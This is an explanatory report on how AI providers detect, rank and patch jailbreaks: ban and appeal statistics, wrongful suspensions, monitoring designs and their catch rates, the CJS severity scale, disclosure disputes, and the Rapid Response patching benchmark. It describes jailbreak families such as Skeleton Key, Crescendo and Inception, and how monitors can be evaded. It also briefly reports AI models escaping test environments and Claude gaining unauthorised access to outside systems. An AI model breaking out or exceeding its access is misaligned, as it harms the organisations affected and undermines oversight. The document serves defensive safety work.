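Anthropic publishes totals every six months. The figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign site page that quotes Anthropic's earlier report. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
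| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of successful appeals roughly tripled. The totals don't show whether Anthropic banned more innocent users or reviewed appeals more carefully.

They also don't give a false-positive rate, which would be the share of legitimate accounts that were wrongly banned. The 42,000 reversals are about 0.4% of bans. More than 96% of banned users didn't appeal, and some of them may have been innocent people who gave up or opened another account. The figures also leave out any appeals that Anthropic wrongly rejected.

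The figures are even less informative about jailbreak search, because the total combines violations of the usage policy, the terms of service and the rules on supported countries, with no breakdown by reason. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day on average in the first half of 2026. The 33,000 accounts in the earlier example of a divided search would be about half a day's bans, or 0.3% of the six-month total. To judge how well a provider stops searches, an outsider would need to know how many accounts it banned for jailbreak search, how many queries those accounts had sent before they were banned, and how many of those bans it later reversed.

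OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company includes warnings in its count of suspensions, and that a single piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. Adding up the suspensions would therefore overstate how many people lost access.

### Mistakes and complaints

Security researchers have good reason to worry about false alarms, because much of their work looks like an attack. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a researcher known as @log4j for "Cyber Abuse". According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听*, 2026), he had been using OpenAI's tools to study the software of his own Samsung television. He stood to lose about $500 in credit. OpenAI restored the account after 11 days, apologised and said the deactivation had been a mistake.

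An OpenAI researcher said publicly that Codex never prohibited reverse engineering, and that the blocks were mostly accidental because the boundary was hard to draw. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* (2026) covered similar complaints about both companies' coding tools. A boundary that the provider finds hard to draw is a poor basis for an immediate ban, and a temporary limit would have harmed the blocked researcher much less.

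凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), published on the Chinese news site ifeng, reports further complaints from early November. One customer on ChatGPT's $200-a-month plan lost access without warning despite belonging to OpenAI's cybersecurity access programme. The customer suspected that the cause was connecting through VPN servers in different regions, but OpenAI didn't confirm this. Another paying user learned that OpenAI had linked the account to one it had closed earlier. This user denied having any other account and appealed, but OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later. Nobody outside OpenAI can check who was right, but if the link was false, an innocent person lost a paid account and couldn't recover it by appealing.

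Some wrongful suspensions come from technical faults rather than bad judgement. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status updates, records a fault on 5 June that wrongly suspended some accounts, to which OpenAI restored access the same day. On OpenAI's forum, rvarella asked in *Account Deactivated* why the company was rejecting appeals after a bug had closed accounts. OpenAI confirmed in reply that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some. An appeal is of little use if the reviewer relies on the same faulty record that caused the ban, so a second reviewer should at least look at the original evidence.

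These stories can't show how common mistakes are, since people whose accounts work normally have no reason to post about them. Several of the users lost access to old conversations, notes or work files as well as the model. A provider could reduce the damage by letting suspended users export their saved data and by freezing unused credit until the appeal ends.

### Exemptions for testers and professionals

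Providers need some people to attack their safeguards, but ordinary enforcement would stop these testers unless their accounts were exempt from bans, as those of UK AISI's researchers were. OpenAI's policies allow case-by-case exceptions for specific partners. OpenAI considers a partner's own safeguards before granting an exception, which covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. An independent researcher without such an agreement can break the rules just by testing.

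A provider can exempt an approved tester from bans but still count the tester's flags and raise an alarm if the activity moves to a new subject or network address. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI has customers set up a project and a list of allowed IP addresses before they send any requests. This would make a stolen API key harder to use from elsewhere.

Microsoft offers a different kind of exemption, from human review, but only to customers that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible programme. Some advanced models have stricter conditions. Automated review can continue, and if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to turn human review back on to lower the risk of throttling or suspension. The exemption is reasonable for a hospital or a law firm with confidential data, but it means nobody at Microsoft can read the prompts and see that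 they are harmless.

Anthropic runs a verification programme for cybersecurity work, and ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) explains why some of its intended users resent it. The blogger, a senior engineer, asked Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in a product he was responsible for. It found one that needed only a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it before it could make the change. Applying for an exemption would have meant waiting several working days, showing identification and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed and fixed the problem.

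His main complaint is that criminals can use unrestricted models without asking anyone, so the safeguards mostly delay defenders. This is hard to dispute for his own task, since an open-weight model was good enough. The argument is weaker for tasks that only the most capable models can do, because attackers have no equally good substitute. Even then, approval next week is little help to a defender who has to fix a flaw today. Providers could quickly grant limited access, for example to work on code that the user can prove they control, and keep the slower checks for more dangerous requests.

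### A separate service for biology

Under a 2024 proposal, the provider would remove sensitive biology, especially virology and synthetic biology, from the main model's training data and check that the model had little knowledge of it. A second model would have that knowledge, and customers would have to pass an identity check to use it. They might also pay five times the usual price, to cover the monitoring and discourage unnecessary use.

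Several different AI monitors would read the traffic, and human experts would examine perhaps the most suspicious 1% of queries. If the experts confirmed a jailbreak attempt, the provider would ban the customer permanently. If they found evidence of bioterrorism, the provider would also inform the FBI.

The argument for this design is that each check can be quite unreliable if an attacker needs many answers. Suppose the monitors send only 0.1% of harmless queries to the experts and catch each harmful one with a probability of just 5%. The chance of catching an attacker at least once in n harmful queries is

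1 − 0.95ⁿ.

For 100 queries, this is 99.4%. The proposal assumes that a weapons project would need hundreds of queries because its members would want ongoing advice rather than a single answer.

If 10 good answers were enough, the chance of catching the attacker would fall to 40%. A highly capable model might give such answers, and critics called this the proposal's main long-term weakness. The formula also assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught. A universal jailbreak that reliably fooled both the model and the monitors would get through every time, so the provider would have to catch the attacker while they were still searching for it. If 200 attackers each sent 100 queries, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one escaped. To address this, the proposal would have the provider strengthen the monitoring or close the service if more than three investigations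 were open at once.

Honest customers might also leave. A student who works on vaccines might prefer a competitor less likely to ban them, so a strict provider could lose business to a careless one. But the design would confine the heaviest monitoring to people who need advanced biology. Everyone else could use the main service with fewer checks, because its model would contain little dangerous knowledge.

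### Slowing every search

Some measures make a search harder without accusing any account. Anthropic reproduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking and did a preliminary analysis of possible defences, which Davies and colleagues summarise in an appendix. Three changes to how a provider judges a single query looked promising:

- **Using probes.** A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of the text. Prompts that fool it may be harder to find.
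- **Training on successful attacks.** A classifier that has learned from prompts found by this method may recognise new ones.
- **Choosing between two classifiers at random.** This may help even if an attacker could defeat either one alone.

Choosing randomly between two classifiers probably helps because the same prompt can pass once and fail the next time. The search program then needs more queries to tell whether a revision was an improvement, and a finished prompt has to get past both classifiers to work reliably. Honest users would notice some inconsistency, since the provider might block a borderline question and then allow it on a second try.

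The appendix gives no figures for how much any of these changes slows a search, and Davies and colleagues expect that such defences can't fully prevent one. Even so, a modest delay is more useful when the provider also closes accounts. If a change doubled the number of queries needed against Constitutional Classifiers, the attacker would pay only $330 more in query fees but another $33,000 for accounts, assuming the earlier limit of 20 queries per account and a price of one dollar per account.

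## Finding and ranking the jailbreaks that need a patch

Closing an account ends its search, but the provider can't tell from the closure whether the program had already found a working jailbreak or whether the attacker had shared it. The provider has to learn about working jailbreaks in other ways, then decide which to patch first.

### Where a provider hears about jailbreaks

The delays in this table are rough estimates.

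| Source | Usual delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Later review of outputs | Hours to weeks | Answers that look harmless to the reviewer; conversations the provider didn't keep |
| Records from suspended accounts | Hours to days after the suspension | Searches on other models; jailbreaks that took a person only a few attempts |
| Paid reporting programmes | Days to months | Jailbreaks whose finders prefer to use, sell or publish them |
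| Outside testers | Days to weeks, often before release | Methods and subjects the testers didn't try; anything new after the test |
| Public posts | Minutes to days after the post, though the jailbreak may be much older | Anything people share only in private |

A classifier that checks live traffic has to be fast and cheap. Afterwards, the provider can reread replies with a slower and more capable model, and Anthropic lists such offline monitoring among its safeguards for Claude Fable 5. But a random sample rarely catches a jailbreak that few people use. If the provider rereads 0.1% of conversations and the jailbreak appears in n of them, the chance of rereading at least one is

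1 − 0.999ⁿ,

or about 10% for 100 conversations and 63% for 1,000. The reviewing model also has to recognise the answer as harmful.

Reviews also depend on stored text, and the provider may delete the record of a successful jailbreak long before that of a failed one. A jailbreak usually succeeds because the classifier didn't flag it. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years, but the standard retention period for its most capable models is only 30 days.

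After learning of a new jailbreak, a provider could search past customer traffic for it. Such a search can be quick, as a similar one that didn't involve jailbreaks shows. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the news led Anthropic to reread transcripts of its own security tests. By 30 July, Anthropic had found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

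Outside testers can describe a jailbreak in more detail than a log provides. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that in April 2026, UK AISI's testers took at most six hours to break OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a universal jailbreak. One report may cover only a small part of the problem, though. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A provider facing that many jailbreaks has to group related ones and work out which groups matter most, rather than treat every prompt as a separate flaw.

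Public posts about a jailbreak quickly reach both the provider and attackers. The exposure window may also have opened months before the post, if the poster was already using the jailbreak.

### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

Jailbreaks that a few people use quietly are the hardest to find. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Someone who sells such a tool has good reason to hide the method from Anthropic, since a patch could break the product.

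Criminals also advertise jailbreaks. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes offers on Telegram of jailbreaks for two Claude versions. On 10 June, a day after Fable 5 came out, a dark web forum user claimed to have extracted and bypassed Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat revealing them as a security risk, so the claim may have amounted to little. A provider that watches these markets gets some early warning but still has to check whether an advertised jailbreak exists and works.

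The provider can roughly estimate how many jailbreaks it has missed with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose its own review finds 40 jailbreaks in a month, outside reporters find 30, and 12 are on both lists. If each list were an independent random sample, the total would be about

(40 × 30) / 12 = 100.

The provider knows of 58 different jailbreaks (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 would still be unknown. The true number would probably be higher, because jailbreaks that people hide carefully are less likely to appear on either list.

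### What a failed search leaves behind

A suspended account's queries are useful even if its jailbreak search failed. They usually include many versions of one prompt, and if the provider logged the classifier's scores, it can see which versions came closest to passing.

The provider can replay these prompts on a private copy of its system and have another model grade the answers. Some prompts will have passed the classifier but drawn no harmful answer, because the main model refused or the program had weakened the request too much. Others may be working jailbreaks that the attacker never had time to use. Even prompts that nearly worked can serve as related examples for a patch, before anyone finds or shares a working version. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples.

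Fast detection leaves the provider with fewer examples. In the earlier calculation for an ordinary account, the alarm went off after about 13 queries, of which the classifier would have flagged about four. These early prompts may still be far from a working jailbreak. Letting the search continue would produce better examples, but it could let the attacker succeed. It is safer to close the account and continue the search internally from the last prompt. The provider's own program should progress faster than the attacker's because it can use the classifier's exact scores.

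If the attacker split the search among several accounts, the provider can combine their records once it has linked the accounts. It should check the records before training a patch on them, because an attacker could plant ordinary prompts among the harmful ones to make the patch block legitimate users.

### Reporting programmes and their conditions

When someone finds a jailbreak on another model or in only a few attempts, the provider may have no record of the search and must depend on someone reporting it. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many researchers who find flaws don't report them, while others tell only one of the affected developers. The table lists the options for reporting a jailbreak, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave described them in August 2026.

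| Company | Way to report | Conditions and problems |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty programme, by application | Confidentiality agreement that still applies after a fix |
| Anthropic, for cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Programme open to anyone | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; researchers agree the timing of publication with Anthropic |
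| OpenAI, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty programme, by application | Confidentiality agreement that covers prompts, answers and findings |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No way to describe the method; no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Email address | No sign that anyone reads the reports |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Excludes jailbreaks from its programme for security flaws |

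The entry for SpaceXAI is based on Barton-Cooper's own experience. In October 2025, he emailed the company a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of the model giving step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

Confidentiality agreements make sense because a jailbreak is most dangerous between its publication and the patch. But an agreement with no end date also keeps the public from learning how often safeguards fail and how long they take to fix. It's also unclear whether a researcher who has signed one may warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and report to governments and other affected companies at any time. They have a stake in this, since both have reported jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models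 for several developers.

Google says it has no programme because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. That may be true of the underlying weakness, which could require changes in how Google trains its models, but it's a poor reason to turn reports away, because Google has to know what is broken before it can fix it. Companies may also have a less public reason to leave reports unanswered. Legal scholars have warned since 2024 that a developer's own record of a risk could later help someone sue it for negligence.

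Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI can also warn one another through an information-sharing arrangement set up by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they belong to. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), described the arrangement to a US congressional subcommittee in June as the first of its kind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement. SpaceXAI isn't a member, so a report sent to one of the six companies may never reach it.

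### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A provider that receives many jailbreak reports needs to rank them. In July 2026, after an alleged jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies have long used to rate flaws in ordinary software.

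An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | No gain | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks and types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | A wide range |
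| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with language models a working attack takes | Much expert work | The model does almost everything |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

The sum of the scores determines the level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and assigns CJS-0. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 125 at CJS-1, so a small team should start with the highest-level jailbreaks.

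Anthropic may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output so dangerous that it needs its own response (such as a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software), the lack of a quick fix, and another open problem that makes the jailbreak much worse. The rule against lowering the level prevents a company from arguing a bad result down after the calculation, but the company still chooses the four scores that go into it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but would like independent experts to be able to review a developer's grade.

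In its explanation of the scale, Anthropic describes how jailbreaks are graded but doesn't set a patching deadline or promise a response to a CJS-4 jailbreak. A government could learn from the level how dangerous Anthropic considers a jailbreak, but it would have to ask separately how soon Anthropic would fix it.

Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that made a model find it just before then would have given an attacker something no other tool could. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero. A provider therefore has to rescore its open jailbreaks as other models and tools improve.

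### A narrow and a universal jailbreak

Two invented cases show how the scoring works at its extremes.

| | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The model finds one well-known flaw in an old program | The model writes working attacks on most common kinds of software |
| Capability gain | Zero, because free scanners find the same flaw | Highest, because it saves experts a great deal of work |
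| Breadth | Zero | Highest |
| Ease of weaponization | Highest, because anyone can paste in the prompt | Highest, for the same reason |
| Discoverability | Highest, because the prompt is on social media | Highest, for the same reason |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The narrow jailbreak is public and anyone can use it, but it gets CJS-0 because it gives attackers nothing new. If it instead got the model to find an unknown critical flaw in software that most large companies run, and a trusted tester reported it privately, capability gain would rise to the highest score, while breadth would stay at zero and discoverability would fall to zero. The calculated level would probably be in the middle of the scale, but Anthropic could raise it because of the danger of that one output.

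The universal jailbreak could also get a lower level because it is secret. That makes sense if only the tester knows about it, but the provider can't be sure of this because someone else may have found the same jailbreak and kept quiet.

Automated search makes discoverability harder to score. Boundary Point Jailbreaking took months to develop, which suggests a score of zero, but each search with the finished program cost only a few hundred dollars. A cautious provider would base the score on the cost of rerunning the search, because attackers may already have a similar program.

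### Other scales and progress towards a common one

0DIN, a company that collects jailbreak reports, uses a formula that rewards different qualities. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a jailbreak out of 10:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F).

V is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, M is the share of tested models it affects, R is the share of subjects someone can adapt it to, and F is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 because it affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces answers with an average quality of 80%. The formula has no term for capability gain, so a jailbreak that extracts widely available information from every chatbot could outrank one that gives an expert something new from a single model. This makes the formula useful for measuring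 how common a weakness is, but the CJS scale is more useful for deciding what to patch first.

No revised version of the CJS scale seems to have come out since July. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on an industry-wide version with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use. The system is still only a proposal, but it may have grown out of the July draft, since its criteria resemble three of Anthropic's axes and all four companies belong to the Forum.

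Google is helping to write a scale for jailbreak reports but offers outsiders no proper way to send them. OpenAI grades reports in its bounty programme using a rubric that researchers can't see. UK AISI mainly finds jailbreaks itself. Neither it nor the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, appears to have published its own severity scale for jailbreaks.

### The dispute over unanswered reports

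iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news article that links to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, covers a December 2026 complaint about what happens after someone reports a jailbreak. A security researcher had found seven ways to jailbreak language models and described them in July with collaborators from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies handle security flaws. Two of the seven worked on Claude, and he reported both to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved.

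A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, the researcher retried one of the jailbreaks, called Inception, and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) dates the listing to 19 November. The researcher says that Anthropic didn't answer his messages about the problem, and that even the most basic list of banned prompts would have caught it. If his result is right, this criticism is fair, because the hard part of patching is blocking new variants and he hadn't changed the prompts.

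Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied in public. The researcher retested only one of the two jailbreaks, so the other may well have stopped working. What Claude revealed also matters. Across all the models he tested, the jailbreaks produced instructions for petrol bombs and methamphetamine, which are fairly easy to find elsewhere. They also produced advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant, which would be more serious if accurate. All these subjects fall outside the CJS scale and Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks.

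The researcher connects the unanswered reports to the incidents in which Claude entered outside systems. But those incidents began in security tests, and it's not obvious that patching a chatbot jailbreak would have prevented them.

An older public record, CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), also describes a jailbreak called Inception, which may be the same one. It credits David Kuzsmar with reporting the jailbreak. CERT notified Anthropic on 6 March 2025 and published the record 50 days later. If the two are the same, Anthropic had known of the problem for about 20 months when the researcher tried the jailbreak again. CERT listed eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It considered the jailbreak low severity on its own but said the number of affected services increased the risk.

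CERT wrote that various companies had made statements and changed their services to block the jailbreaks. But its record lists seven companies and includes a statement from only one, DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak. It has no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. CERT can contact companies and publish what it knows, but it evidently can't make them answer.

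This weakens the case for simply sending jailbreak reports through CERT, as researchers from several American universities began to do in July 2026 with a tool called FLARE-AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation with a stronger role. It would grade each report, notify every affected company at once, set a limited period of secrecy and publish how long each fix took. Publishing these times would put some pressure on slow companies if the organisation tested each fix itself before recording it.

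A provider can do much of that testing without outside help. It can save the exact prompts from every report, retry them before marking the report as resolved, and run the full collection on each new model and classifier before release. If the original Inception prompts worked again, an automatic test would then detect it, even if no one read the researcher's emails.

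## Building a patch from a few examples

A useful patch has to stop variants of a jailbreak that nobody has tried yet, and the provider may have only one example to build it from. Making the classifier stricter overall would also block more legitimate requests.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) developed a method for building such patches and a benchmark for comparing them. They were pessimistic about finding a permanent defence because attackers had broken some of the strongest published defences within hours of release, and a decade of research on image classifiers had made little progress against similar attacks. They therefore suggested that providers concentrate on noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly.

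### The method

1. **Collect.** The provider gathers a few successful jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues assume that it can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, for example through a slower review.
2. **Proliferate.** A language model writes many variants of each example, aimed at different harmful requests.
3. **Add harmless queries.** The provider mixes in ordinary queries, so that the safeguard also learns what to allow.
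4. **Update.** The provider uses both sets to change the safeguard.
5. **Reset the threshold.** If the safeguard gives each prompt a score, the provider adjusts the score at which it blocks, so that it refuses no more ordinary queries than before.

Without the last step, a new classifier could look better just because it blocks more of everything. If it blocks more jailbreaks at the same refusal rate, it must be better at telling jailbreaks from other requests.

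### Generating variants

*Proliferation* means generating many variants of an observed jailbreak to train a patch. In the benchmark, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, received one jailbreak at a time, summarised the jailbreak's strategy, and applied that strategy to a different harmful request. An automated jailbreak search also produces many prompts, but its aim is to find any that work, whereas proliferated prompts are meant to stay close to the example.

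Many variants did not make the harmful request they were supposed to make. One was meant to ask for bomb-making instructions but instead asked how to build an emergency warning device from household items. A classifier trained to block such prompts could learn to refuse harmless questions, so a provider should check the variants before using them.

Some models also refuse to write variants. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini, which lets developers adjust its safety filters, because GPT and Claude models refused the task. A provider could presumably avoid this problem by using an internal model without the usual refusals.

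### Five kinds of patch

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of turning the examples and variants into a patch. The training time for the fine-tuned classifier comes from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the company's stricter protections against biological and other weapons. The other speeds are rough estimates.

| Patch | Time to build | Running cost | Typical failure |
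|---|---|---|---|
| Text-matching rules | Minutes to hours | Almost none | Misses reworded attacks |
| Fine-tuned input classifier | 30 to 40 minutes of training | No more than the old classifier | Becomes too strict on related harmless topics |
| Classifier on embeddings | Minutes, once the variants exist | Very low | Misses altered attacks |
| Examples in the classifier's prompt | Seconds for each new example | A longer prompt for the classifier on every query | Has little to go on if no stored example is similar |
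| Text added to the user's prompt | Minutes to hours | A longer prompt for the main model | Improves little with more variants |

For the text-matching rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a pattern for each jailbreak and variant. If the pattern missed its target or matched a harmless query, the model received the error and tried again, up to five times. The safeguard blocked any prompt that matched a pattern. Staff can read these rules and quickly delete any that cause trouble, which is harder to do with what a neural network has learned.

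For the fine-tuned classifier, the researchers retrained Llama Guard 2, an open safety classifier from Meta. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training took one pass over 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and variants, depending on the target model, and an equal number of harmless queries.

The third patch converts each prompt into an embedding x and computes the probability of a jailbreak as

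P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Peng and colleagues gave each harmless query five times the weight of a jailbreak, which made the classifier less likely to block queries. Training this patch takes little compute because only w and b change, but the patch can use only the information that the embedding preserves.

The fourth patch involves no training. For each new query, the system finds the five most similar jailbreaks or variants in its collection and gives them to Llama Guard 2 as examples for classifying the query.

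The last patch is meant to make the main model refuse. For each known attack, Claude wrote a short reminder of the model's principles and revised it for up to five rounds, until the reminder stopped the attack but still let the model answer a harmless prompt. The system finds the known attack most similar to each new query and adds that attack's reminder to the end of the query.

### The benchmark

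The benchmark covers six families of attack. Each family has three sets of prompts, one to learn from and two for testing. One test set uses the same technique as the examples, and the other uses an altered version, as an attacker might after noticing a patch.

| Family | What the provider sees | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A request that a program has repeatedly rewritten | Adds translated or misspelled words |
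| ReNeLLM | A harmful request inside a coding or table-editing task | Uses a different writing task |
| Skeleton Key | An attempt to change the model's rules on refusal | Adds another instruction |
| Many-shot | A very long prompt with many examples of harmful answers | Contains more examples |
| Crescendo | A conversation that gradually approaches a forbidden topic | Encodes the user's messages |
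| Cipher | An encoded request | Uses a different code |

Each set covers 100 harmful requests from the public collection AdvBench, and no two sets share a request. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each protected by Llama Guard 2. The generating model tried 1,000 times to produce variants for each family. Many-shot jailbreaking never worked on GPT-4o, so the researchers left that combination out. They measured refusals of harmless queries on WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, after filtering out inappropriate content.

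### Results

After one example from each family, the fine-tuned classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the seen attacks and 93.6% on the altered ones. These are relative reductions, so an attack that had worked on 50% of requests would still work on 0.2% of them in its original form and 3.2% in its altered form.

Text-matching rules also did well on the seen attacks, with more than a 15-fold reduction after one example per family. But on altered attacks, the rules and the classifier on embeddings both lost much more of their effect than the fine-tuned classifier did. Examples in the classifier's prompt held up better. The text added to users' prompts sometimes worked better on altered attacks than on seen ones, perhaps because a reminder about the model's principles doesn't depend on the exact wording of an attack.

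More variants helped the fine-tuned classifier most. Without any, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded against it, across seen and altered attacks. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants per family, about 1.3% did. The researchers kept the training set the same size by repeating prompts when they had fewer variants, so the improvement came from variety, not extra training. The same increase in variants roughly halved the attack success rate against the rules and the embedding classifier, but hardly changed it against the added text.

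Without variants, the added reminder did better than both the rules and the fine-tuned classifier. A provider could therefore add a reminder straight away and replace it with a fine-tuned classifier once the variants are ready.

Using a stronger model to generate variants helped less than generating more of them. Peng and colleagues tried models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Going from the weakest to the strongest lowered the jailbreaks' success rate against the fine-tuned classifier by about 40%, although some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. The other patches gained very little from stronger models.

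All five patches raised the refusal rate on WildChat, and the fine-tuned classifier raised it least. That result makes the classifier look slightly better than it is, because it had also trained on WildChat queries. Peng and colleagues say it may partly have learned what WildChat queries look like. They also reset its threshold on the training data, where a classifier usually makes fewer mistakes than on new queries.

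### What the benchmark leaves out

The test used a fixed set of attacks, including altered versions, but no program searched for a way past the finished patch. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows how the patching works may be able to design attacks around it. Human testers can miss such attacks too. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks that its participants had missed.

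The harmless queries were also easy, because WildChat contains few that a patch is likely to block by mistake. Most people who chat with a model don't send encoded messages, invent elaborate role-play scenes or ask about virology. A cipher patch could refuse every encoded message and barely raise the refusal rate on ordinary chats, but it would block legitimate messages from someone who teaches cryptography.

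The benchmark used models from 2024 and general harmful requests, such as how to steal someone's identity. It therefore gives little evidence about specialised biology questions, where a classifier has to separate dangerous knowledge from ordinary research.

### Tests on real attacks

Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from testers who had attacked an earlier version of its classifiers. It sorted the prompts by time, generated variants from the first half and tested the new classifier on the second half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is stronger evidence than the results on the benchmark's altered attacks, because the later prompts contained whatever the testers tried next. But the testers were attacking the old classifier and couldn't respond to the patch.

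The patch also made the classifier flag more harmless biology questions. On the biology questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult graduate-level exam questions, the false-positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A university biologist would probably notice that increase even if most customers didn't. Anthropic expected training on more harmless advanced biology to reduce these false positives.

Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, but putting it into production sometimes took days longer. In those cases, faster training would hardly shorten the exposure window. Anthropic generally estimates one to ten days for adjusting its classifiers, and weeks or months for jailbreaks that need a new kind of defence.

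Huang and colleagues repeated the method in 2026 with Llama Guard 4 and newer Gemini models. They trained a classifier on 3,000 generated jailbreaks and 3,000 WildChat queries. It wrongly flagged 0.8% to 3.2% of the prompts in four harmless sets, one of which consists of safe questions that sound dangerous. The method still works reasonably well with newer models, but at these rates a provider with a million harmless queries a day would refuse at least 8,000. Huang and colleagues also showed that attackers who supply some of the examples can corrupt the patch.

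### Teaching the classifier what to allow

One way to reduce false positives is to also train the classifier on harmless prompts in the same form as the jailbreak. If every role-play prompt in its training data is an attack, it may learn to block all role-play. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses such harmless prompts to train a commercial classifier from Sangfor, a Chinese security company.

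Sangfor's staff confirm each new threat and provide at least 30 examples. If the threat is a new jailbreak technique, language models work out how it changes a prompt, then make the same changes to harmful and harmless requests. If it is a new kind of harmful content, the models write pairs of similar requests with different purposes, such as one that asks for help running illegal gambling and one that asks how to discourage it. Each round produces about 4,000 samples, half of them harmless.

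The system then runs the current classifier eight times on each sample. It marks a sample as hard if the classifier gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 80% or less. All the hard samples and some of the easy ones go into the training set. The table shows the results for two threats, from tests run mostly on real customer traffic.

| Training data | Role-play attacks blocked | Harmless role-play refused | Gambling requests blocked | Harmless gambling questions refused |
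|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 97.4% | 66.9% | 42.6% | 17.8% |
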